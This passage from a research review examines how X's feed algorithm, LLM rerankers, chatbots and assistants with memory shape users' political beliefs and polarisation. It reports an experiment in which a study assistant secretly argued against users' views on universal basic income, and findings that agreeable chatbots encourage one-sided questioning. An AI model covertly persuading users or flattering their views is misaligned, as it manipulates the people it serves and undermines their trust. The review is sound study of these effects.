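| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

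Only the people who used the chronological feed both before and during the study gave noticeably different answers. The other three groups had all used the algorithmic feed recently, and their answers were similar whether or not they were still using it. One would expect this pattern if using the algorithmic feed shifts opinions and the shift lasts.

### How followed accounts could carry the effect

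Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow:

1. The algorithmic feed shows a user more posts from conservatives and political activists.
2. The user follows some of the conservative activists.
3. Posts from those accounts then appear in the user's chronological feed as well, so switching the algorithm off does not remove them.

The evidence for the first step comes from participants who installed a browser extension (784 at the start of the study and 599 at the end). The extension recorded the first 100 posts in both of each participant's feeds, regardless of which feed they were assigned, and a language model labelled the posts.

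| Source of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Others | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The researchers compared each person's two feeds and found that the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, a relative increase of about 20 per cent. The share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher, a relative increase of about 3 per cent. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative posts in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Posts in the algorithmic feed had also received more likes, an average of 13,212 compared with 2,781 in the other feed. These likes came from all X users and do not measure how participants responded.

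For the second step, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed, including 556 who had begun on the chronological feed. Among those 556, people who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts, by 0.17 s.d. (0.03 to 0.31), and more conservative activists, by 0.18 s.d. (0.05 to 0.32). They did not detectably follow more liberal accounts or news outlets.

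The algorithm promoted both liberal and conservative activists, raising their shares of the feed by 3.1 and 2.8 percentage points respectively. Exposure therefore cannot fully explain the difference in whom people followed. Republicans and Independents may have been more willing to follow someone new, or conservative activists may have been more persuasive, but the study does not test either possibility.

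The third step has the least data behind it. By the end of the study, the share of conservative posts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. There was no such difference before the study. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if about 24 per cent of them had begun on the chronological feed, the comparison includes only about 145 people.

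A few new follows can produce a change of that size. Suppose Maya's chronological feed has 100 posts a day, 15 of them conservative. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows her four conservative activists who each post three times a day, and she follows them. She still follows them when she switches back, so her chronological feed now has 112 posts a day, 27 of them conservative. The conservative share has risen from 15 to 24 per cent.

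Switching the algorithm off increased posts from liberal news outlets in people's feeds by 0.50 s.d. and posts from conservative ones by 0.28 s.d., while the overall share of conservative posts did not detectably change. This return of news coverage did not shift opinions within seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to accounts they have chosen to follow.

This mechanism could also explain why leaving a platform sometimes has political effects that removing its algorithm does not. A person who deactivates Facebook stops seeing the accounts they follow there, while a person with a chronological feed still sees them.

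### Did exposure narrow?

The algorithm's effect on variety depends on which kind of variety one measures. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic feed. If political posts count as either liberal or conservative, the Shannon entropy of that average mix rises from 0.21 to 0.31, so by this measure the algorithm made Democrats' political exposure more varied. Among Republicans and Independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent, and entropy stayed at about 0.69, close to its maximum for two categories.

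The change was more a shift to the right than a closed bubble. Partisans saw much more from their own side than from the other in both feeds. The shift was larger among Democrats, but their opinions barely changed. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample is too small to test differences between the groups reliably. Exposure to the other side's posts apparently mattered less than how receptive people already were.

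The feed did narrow, however, by type of source. The entropy of the five categories in the table of sources falls from 1.33 in the chronological feed to 1.24 in the algorithmic one, mainly because entertainment's share grew and news's share shrank. These figures describe the average feed, and the entropy of an individual feed could have changed differently.

The study did not measure aggregate diversity. It may well be lower under the algorithm, since a feed that favours posts with thousands of likes tends to show many people the same ones. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) found, in a simulation based on Italian Twitter data, that a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts and made different accounts' audiences overlap more.

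X's algorithm seems to have favoured right-wing content both before and after the 2023 experiment. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that it did so well before Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found the same lean in November 2024. The study used a language model to run 1,120 accounts on X, each with a fixed political character that determined which posts it liked and whom it followed. The algorithmic feed contained 22 per cent more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed for left-leaning accounts, and 25 per cent more for right-leaning ones.

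Right-leaning accounts also saw 17 per cent fewer left-leaning posts, while left-leaning accounts saw no clear change in left-leaning posts. That is closer to a filter bubble, but only for right-leaning accounts. All of these accounts were new, and X may treat established users differently.

### Does the effect outlast the algorithm?

The evidence that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", as Nature Asia puts it, comes from people who were already on the algorithmic feed before the study began. The experiment did not test this directly, because people who switched to the algorithm were still using it when they answered the second survey, and nobody then switched them back at random and surveyed them again.

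The people who started with the algorithm on had not been randomly assigned to it. Earlier exposure may have raised their score for Republican priorities from about 38 to 43, and the increase may have persisted after the algorithm was switched off. Alternatively, they might be people whom feeds hardly affect and who would have scored 43 on either feed, so switching the algorithm off had no effect to reverse. Both explanations predict the same four averages.

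People who began on the chronological feed were slightly older than those who began on the algorithmic feed (51.6 years on average, against 50.1), more often white and college graduates, and they used X more for hard news. When the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, the asymmetry remained. The effects also did not vary with how likely a person was, based on these characteristics, to begin on the chronological feed. These checks make a demographic explanation unlikely, but they cannot rule out traits that the survey did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues suggest autonomy and a desire for control. Someone who has chosen to turn an algorithm off may react to it differently from someone who never has.

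Another difficulty is that the algorithmic feed was the default, so many people who began on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one at some point. If first exposure has a lasting effect, it should already have affected them. Perhaps their exposure was brief, or the algorithm of 2023 promoted different accounts from earlier versions. The effects of earlier exposure may also have faded, which would count against the idea that they last.

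Dropout is a smaller concern. Of the people who had to change feeds, 22.7 per cent left the study, against 20.9 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077), though Möller found it striking and described the first group as "significantly more likely" to leave. The researchers also recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

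The study's public registration, Hodler (2023), *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, describes a single comparison between everyone assigned to the algorithmic feed and everyone assigned to the chronological one. It does not mention analysing participants separately by the feed they started on. Weighting the two published estimates by group size gives a pooled effect of about 0.02 standard deviations on the combined index, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

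Splitting the analysis makes sense because pooling treats switching on and switching off as having equal and opposite effects. But the researchers seem not to have predicted the asymmetry. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) calls it "very surprising at first", and Widmer told PsyPost that the researchers had not expected it. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers predicted the asymmetry in advance and then found it in a second experiment, particularly as the first estimate, from a group of 1,206 people, may exaggerate the true effect.

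To test directly whether the changes in opinion persist, researchers could switch chronological users to the algorithm, return a random half of them to the chronological feed after seven weeks, and survey everyone again some months later. They could also test the proposed mechanism by hiding the newly followed accounts from some of those who went back. If those users' opinions returned to their starting point while others' did not, the followed accounts would be responsible.

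### What outside experts made of it

The four researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) consider the experiment rigorous and differ mainly in the conclusions they draw from it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, sees the shift in opinion as a by-product of ranking for attention. He thinks the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be more conservative in the United States in 2023, and that the same system could favour the left elsewhere. The experiment is consistent with this view but cannot confirm it, because it compared whole feeds and did not vary what the algorithm was designed to maximise.

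Belén Laspra, a philosopher, stresses that people changed their positions on particular issues without changing parties. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, points out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over time, and that the study does not cover people new to X, who would be encountering the algorithm for the first time.

X can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the code X has since released uses AI to fill most of the "For you" feed, so the effects measured in 2023 may not apply to the current feed.

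## Posts that users dislike: what ranking by engagement selects on X

The 2023 experiment on X found that the algorithmic feed raised engagement, but people also engage with posts they dislike. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that Facebook and Twitter posts about political opponents drew especially large numbers of comments and reactions, above all "angry" reactions.

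Engagement can also differ from preference when content doesn't provoke anger. In the experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose items matched to what they actually wanted than items matched to what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed the former more. However, they felt their time was less well spent on those items and were less inclined to use the service again.

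### How an unwelcome post reaches the top

In August 2026 X published the weights it uses to rank posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, the model predicts about sixty possible responses to each post. To score the post, X multiplies the probability of a like by 0.5 and the probability of a reply by 5. Posts from accounts the user does not follow then lose a quarter of their score.

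Suppose Maya cares about wildlife, and X is choosing between two posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a restored pond, from a charity she follows | 20% | 2% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 |
| Stranger's post mocking conservationists | 1% | 6% | 0.75 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.06) = 0.23 |

The stranger's post ranks higher, although Maya is twenty times less likely to like it. She replies that it is disgraceful, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one. If her reply raises her predicted chance of replying to similar posts from 6 to 8 per cent, the next such post scores 0.30.

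Maya could mark such posts "not interested", which has a weight of −43.2 in the list reproduced in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). If the system predicted even a 0.1 per cent chance that she would, the stranger's score would fall from 0.229 to 0.196, just below the photo's. But the system has to learn that she might, and people who stop to argue may never press the button.

According to comments in the code, rare actions get larger weights partly so that their small probabilities affect the score at all, so the weights do not mean that X values a reply ten times as much as a like. Platforms also change their weights often. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

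### Users' values and the posts X promotes

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X promotes posts that fit what its users care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey measured how important each person found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" and "For you" feeds, and a language model labelled the values the posts expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For you".

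They compared the two orderings with a Spearman rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. A result of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship. Suppose Maya ranks four values as nature, caring, tradition, security, while the feed favours them in the order tradition, security, nature, caring. Each value is two places out, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96 ÷ 60 = −0.6.

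Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values the algorithm promoted conflicted mildly with users' own (correlation −0.15, 95 per cent interval −0.17 to −0.13). This conflict was almost entirely among Democrats.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
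| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication again found a conflict for Democrats (−0.20) but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). Participants underestimated the conflict. On average, members of both parties thought the algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own.

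These figures cover only posts from accounts people follow, so they don't measure how well posts from other accounts fit users' values. A post that conflicts with a user's values also isn't necessarily one the user dislikes. Someone who ranks tradition low may still enjoy a post about a village festival, and Epstein and colleagues did not ask participants whether they wanted to see each post.

### Are angry replies the cause?

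Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and that X shows them more such posts in response. Each party's likes and reposts matched its own values, so replies are a more plausible explanation. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but the weight X gives them could make their influence large. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers call this weighting "the smoking gun".

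In their paper, they are more cautious and say that future work must test the mechanism causally. The data on replies are thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if 6.8 per cent of those were replies, there were only about 65. The researchers also recorded this engagement in the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so these replies cannot have shaped the feeds in the study. They can only indicate how people had probably behaved before.

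The party gap could also arise without a personal feedback loop. On average, the algorithm promoted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature. If it did this for everyone, it would conflict most with the values of people who put caring and nature first, whatever they replied to. Posts that were popular across the platform also fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a model that learns from everyone's engagement could produce this pattern. X could test these explanations by lowering the reply weight for a random half of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values.

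The best support for the reply mechanism comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, although he posted on 18 August 2026 that the study was "no longer true". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

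The published code contains a smaller change than Bier described. It quadruples the reply weight for original posts, from 5 to 20, when the user and the poster follow each other. If the pond photo had come from such a friend, it would have scored 0.50 and easily outranked the stranger's post. But the boost would also raise posts from an uncle whose politics infuriate Maya, because it raises the score of any friend's post that she is likely to answer.

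Bier said in July that the change was meant to make friends more visible in replies, which had come to feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). In one user's informal count, reported in Zvi's *Twitter Thoughts For You*, followed accounts rose from 27 to 37 per cent of the first 300 items. The increase fits the stated aim, but the count does not measure ragebait, and Bier's post gave no data that outsiders could use to check the reduction.

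### Asking users which posts they want

Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts in their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected their data from 11 to 27 February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, so the audit describes a much older ranking system. For each of 806 American users, they gathered the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

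Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. This section's title therefore fits political tweets much better than the feed as a whole.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 s.d.) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 s.d.). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 s.d. Readers said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own. They gave these answers straight after reading each tweet, so the audit cannot show whether the feelings lasted.

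Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then built the new feed from the ten highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's selection.

However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed also contained about as many attacks on opponents but fewer on the reader's own side, which readers apparently did not want to see. Its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of the engagement-based feed.

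A better variant broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both simulations drew on a small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had already chosen for engagement. If a larger pool contained more civil posts from opponents, users might welcome them.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed real feeds for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. The paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

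A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the intervention.

After three days with no changes, the researchers ran two seven-day experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

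On the day after the experiment, people rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. The comparison applies only to the size of the effect, because the national change accumulated and nobody knows whether the experimental shift outlasted the week. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not detectably in the later survey.

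A thermometer question measures how people feel about a group. Someone can grow two points colder towards Republicans and still want the same tax rate, immigration rules and climate policy. The reverse happened in the 2023 experiment on X, where some policy priorities and views of current events shifted but affective polarisation did not. The 2024 results therefore show that hostile posts can change feelings towards opponents, but do not show whether they change beliefs about policy.

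Neither intervention had a detectable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political ones. Engagement ranking may therefore increase hostility only because it promotes political posts in general, although Milli and colleagues found that the 2023 algorithm also selected the angrier tweets among political ones.

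The experiment also did not test the feedback loop, because the extension applied the same rule however people responded. Its effects therefore came from the mix of posts, which helps explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect where the Meta experiments had not. In Science Media Centre Spain, Quattrociocchi suggests that changing the amount of animosity in a feed has a measurable effect, while changing its political balance often does little.

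### When the bubble contains opponents

A feed shaped by angry replies could be full of opponents, unlike the usual filter bubble, and still be repetitive. Suppose Maya argues about immigration until all twenty political posts in her feed are about it, ten from each side. The feed's Shannon entropy is at its maximum if the posts are classified by political side, but zero if they are classified by topic. An audit that measured only left and right would miss the repetition.

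How often real feeds look like this is uncertain. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22 per cent for far-left users who followed them. Posts expressing values the reader ranks low can also come from political allies, not only opponents. A feed can favour a user's allies and still fill up with conflict, because allies often post about how terrible the other side is.

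Seeing more of the other side does not reliably moderate people either. Bail and colleagues paid partisans to follow accounts from the opposing side, in an experiment summarised in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*. Republicans became more polarised. Democrats did too, but by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Levy's Facebook experiment found that exposure to the other side slightly reduced polarisation.

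The two experiments differed in the material they supplied, as well as in platform and sample. Levy offered participants news outlets, whereas the Twitter experiment used posts from what *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes as the opposing party's opinion leaders. A news report may give readers some reason to understand their opponents, but a politician's attack on their own party may confirm their worst opinions of the other side.

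## Language models that learn from people and then inform them

In the 2024 experiment on hostile posts, a language model labelled the posts and a fixed rule moved them. Language models can also adapt to people, in at least three ways. A model can rerank recommendations based on what one person has watched. An assistant such as ChatGPT can store notes on a user's earlier conversations and consult them before each new answer. A company can train a model on what many people write or choose, so that one person's opinions reach others through the model. Reranking and memory could narrow what one person sees, while training on many people's writing or choices could make a population more alike.

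### Reranking real YouTube recommendations

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had language models reorder YouTube's sidebar recommendations. They used 9,848 overlapping sequences of ten videos that 97 Americans had watched. For each sequence, bots had replayed the person's history and recorded the 30 videos YouTube recommended next.

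Three models reranked the videos: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, its newer and more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, which anyone can download. Each read summaries of the ten watched videos and the 30 candidates, then ranked the candidates by how well they suited the viewer. A second prompt added safeguards, with instructions to vary the topics and politics more and to rank conspiratorial or extreme material lower. The researchers compared these rankings with YouTube's own order and with that of a simpler program that ranked videos by their similarity to the viewing history.

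The main analysis covers right-leaning viewing histories, because the data contained little conspiratorial or extreme material from the left. The table shows how often a video of each type outranked a randomly chosen video of any other type. A ranking that ignored the type would score 50 per cent. "Congenial" videos share the political lean of the viewing history.

| Ranking | Congenial | Conspiratorial or extreme |
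|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 50% | 48% |
| Similarity program | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini with safeguards | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 with safeguards | 46% | 29% |

Without safeguards, all three models moved congenial videos up, and two also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up. When the top five places were weighted to count the first most, conspiratorial or extreme videos made up 20 per cent under YouTube's order and 35 per cent under GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8. Safeguards cut the figure to between 10 and 15 per cent. Political variety in the top ten fell more modestly without safeguards, from the equivalent of about 2.8 equally common political categories to about 2.5.

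The study used one label for both conspiratorial and extreme videos, so it gives no separate figures. The label is also rough. When human judges checked 300 videos, they rejected the label in 38 per cent of the cases where the labelling model had applied it.

Every method reordered the same 30 videos, which YouTube had already chosen for a viewer with that history, so YouTube's score of 50 per cent does not mean that its recommendations were politically neutral. Earlier audits found that YouTube's choices reflect what a person has watched.

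The prompt without safeguards asked for relevant videos and never mentioned politics, but the models still sorted the videos by politics. In a further test with invented histories, the models generally favoured the viewer's side, although all the candidate videos covered the same topic as the history.

This study measures only exposure. Nobody watched videos from the reranked lists, so it cannot show whether people would have clicked on the videos or believed them. The histories were also fixed, so there was no feedback loop.

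### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, studied how people ask questions of a conversational system. In their first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search page or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

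The researchers scored selective questioning as the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone with three favourable queries and two unfavourable ones scores 60 − 40 = 20 per cent. The average score was 1.5 per cent with conventional search and 15 to 16 per cent with the chatbot. Since people made only three or four queries each, the gap is about half a query per person.

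Neither system detectably changed people's stated attitudes, and their essays were equally one-sided whichever they used. But when they later read one article from each side, chatbot users favored the one that matched their views by a wider margin. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for users of conventional search.

The second experiment tested chatbots that leaned towards or against the view each person had stated beforehand.

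| Chatbot | Selective questioning | Attitude change towards original side (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9% | +0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3% | +0.08 |

An agreeable chatbot therefore led people to ask more one-sided questions, which would bring more one-sided answers. The evidence on attitudes is weaker. The difference between the agreeable and neutral chatbots just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and Sharma and colleagues had reused the neutral group from their first experiment instead of assigning all three groups together. The comparison between the two slanted chatbots is cleaner because it uses only the 148 new participants. They differed greatly in their questioning, but there was no detectable difference in attitude change.

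The researchers set each chatbot's slant based on a survey answer, so the experiment shows how people behave once a system has adapted to them, but not that a chatbot would learn that slant by itself. The study took about 20 minutes and had no follow-up survey.

### Assistants with memory

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind did vary memory in *Tailored to you* (2026). They randomly assigned people to discuss their relationships with one of three chatbots for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third received no information about the person. The analysis covers the 992 people who finished.

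With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed. Memory made no detectable difference to closeness, regret about sharing information or acceptance of impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. But the rate at which users revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had memory. These users also ended the study slightly less inclined than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, by 0.23 standard deviations.

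That last question concerns what people think of chatbots. The study did not measure whether the chatbot had changed their beliefs about anything else, such as politics or even the relationships they discussed.

The effect of memory is also hard to separate from that of the chatbot's instructions. After the first session, people in the memory group were already 0.35 standard deviations less receptive to its advice than the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised versions had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies, which may explain the gap. Those instructions could have influenced the later results too.

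Another experiment measured political attitudes for longer but did not vary memory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American registered voters to use an assistant built for the study. People who already used AI could bring a document from their previous assistant that described their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant began secretly arguing against each person's earlier position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

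Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.00 to 0.07), and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. One reason for the difference is that the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the treated group never encountered it.

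These results suggest that occasional remarks from a familiar assistant do little to change a political opinion. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that learns a user's opinions and agrees with them, because the one tested always argued against the user's view. Imported preferences were available in every group, so comparing the groups cannot isolate their effect.

No experiment published in 2026 appears to isolate the effect of an assistant's memory on users' beliefs over repeated sessions. Such an experiment would need to compare assistants with identical instructions, some with memory and some without, and survey users about the same beliefs before, during and after several weeks of use.

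### A slight bias that grew as it passed through a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest experimental evidence on training. Its main experiment used an image-recognition network instead of a language model, which made it possible to measure the bias at every stage.

Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. The researchers trained the network on these 5,000 judgements and showed its answers to 50 new people. For comparison, they replaced the network with human participants who had studied the first group's judgements.

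| Share of "more sad" answers | Through the network | Through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, before seeing any answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, average while seeing answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The new group answered "more sad" 61.4 per cent of the time in the last of six blocks of trials with the network. They judged each array before seeing the network's answer to it, so they were not simply copying. Bias did not detectably increase among people who saw human answers.

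The network amplified the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53 per cent of them are "more sad", a network that always answers "more sad" will match 53 per cent of them, and no other strategy can reliably do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on such labels, it gave that answer every time. When they trained it on otherwise accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

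People also gave more weight to the network's answers, changing their own in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. To separate the effect of the answers from that of their supposed source, the researchers told one group that the network's answers came from a person and another that human answers came from an AI. By the last block, the first group answered "more sad" 55.3 per cent of the time and the second 54.6 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent in the group that knew it was seeing the network's answers. The network's stronger bias and the belief that a machine had produced the answers both seem to have contributed.

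In a related experiment, the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85 per cent of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. After seeing these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2 per cent of trials, up from 32.4 per cent before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

The face experiment followed a bias from people to a machine and on to other people, which most studies of recommenders have not done. But the researchers did not retrain the network on the new group's answers, so they followed the loop only once and did not observe the "snowball effect" their paper describes. They also did not test whether the bias lasted. Participants had little reason to care which answer was right, as with the invented aliens in the earlier study of personalised learning. The loop can also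 spread accuracy, since in another task an algorithm programmed to be accurate improved people's own judgements.

### Could models lock in what people believe?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole populations. It suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority and then learn from the result, until alternatives disappear and a false belief becomes hard to dislodge. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and observational data, but no experiment on people.

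In the mathematical model, users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers private evidence and tells the AI what they currently believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Users treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The loop runs away when

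(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief and λ₂ is the weight users give to the AI's. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With both at 0.05 it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

With millions of users, the threshold looks easy to cross only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead averaged 100 users' opinions, each would have a weight of 0.01, and the loop would run away only if λ₂ exceeded 1, meaning that users trusted the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person may shrink as a group grows. The theorem also counts any miss, however small, as a wrong answer.

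The simulation used 100 copies of a small language model to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had been given all their opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the range. But their instructions told them how far to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence that could correct them.

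The observational data come from WildChat, a collection of about 840,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users of a free website. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after all three version changes they could study, as the hypothesis predicts, though one of these results depended on how they measured variety.

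Most of these figures describe aggregate diversity. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

Messages to a chatbot do not reliably show what people believe, since someone can ask about fewer moral questions without having changed their mind about any of them. A new version of the chatbot may also be better at some tasks, which would change what people use it for even if it had learned nothing from their opinions. Qiu and colleagues could not rule out these explanations. They call for randomised trials, which they think AI companies are best placed to run, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers.

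## Why effects on belief are hard to measure

Even a well-run randomised trial of a feed or chatbot may not show whether the product changes users' beliefs. Researchers can miss an effect if they ask about the wrong kind of belief, recruit too few people to detect small changes or stop following them too soon. Some effects also reach both groups in the trial, so comparing the groups cannot reveal them.

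### Six outcomes that surveys can measure

"Belief" can mean several things, and a feed could change any one of them without the others.

| Outcome | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Belief about a fact | Did violent crime rise last year? |
| Policy attitude | Should prison sentences be longer? |
| Issue priority | Which matters more to you, crime or health care? |
| Party identity | Do you think of yourself as a Democrat, a Republican or neither? |
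| Feeling towards opponents | How warmly do you feel towards the other party, from 0 to 100? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? |

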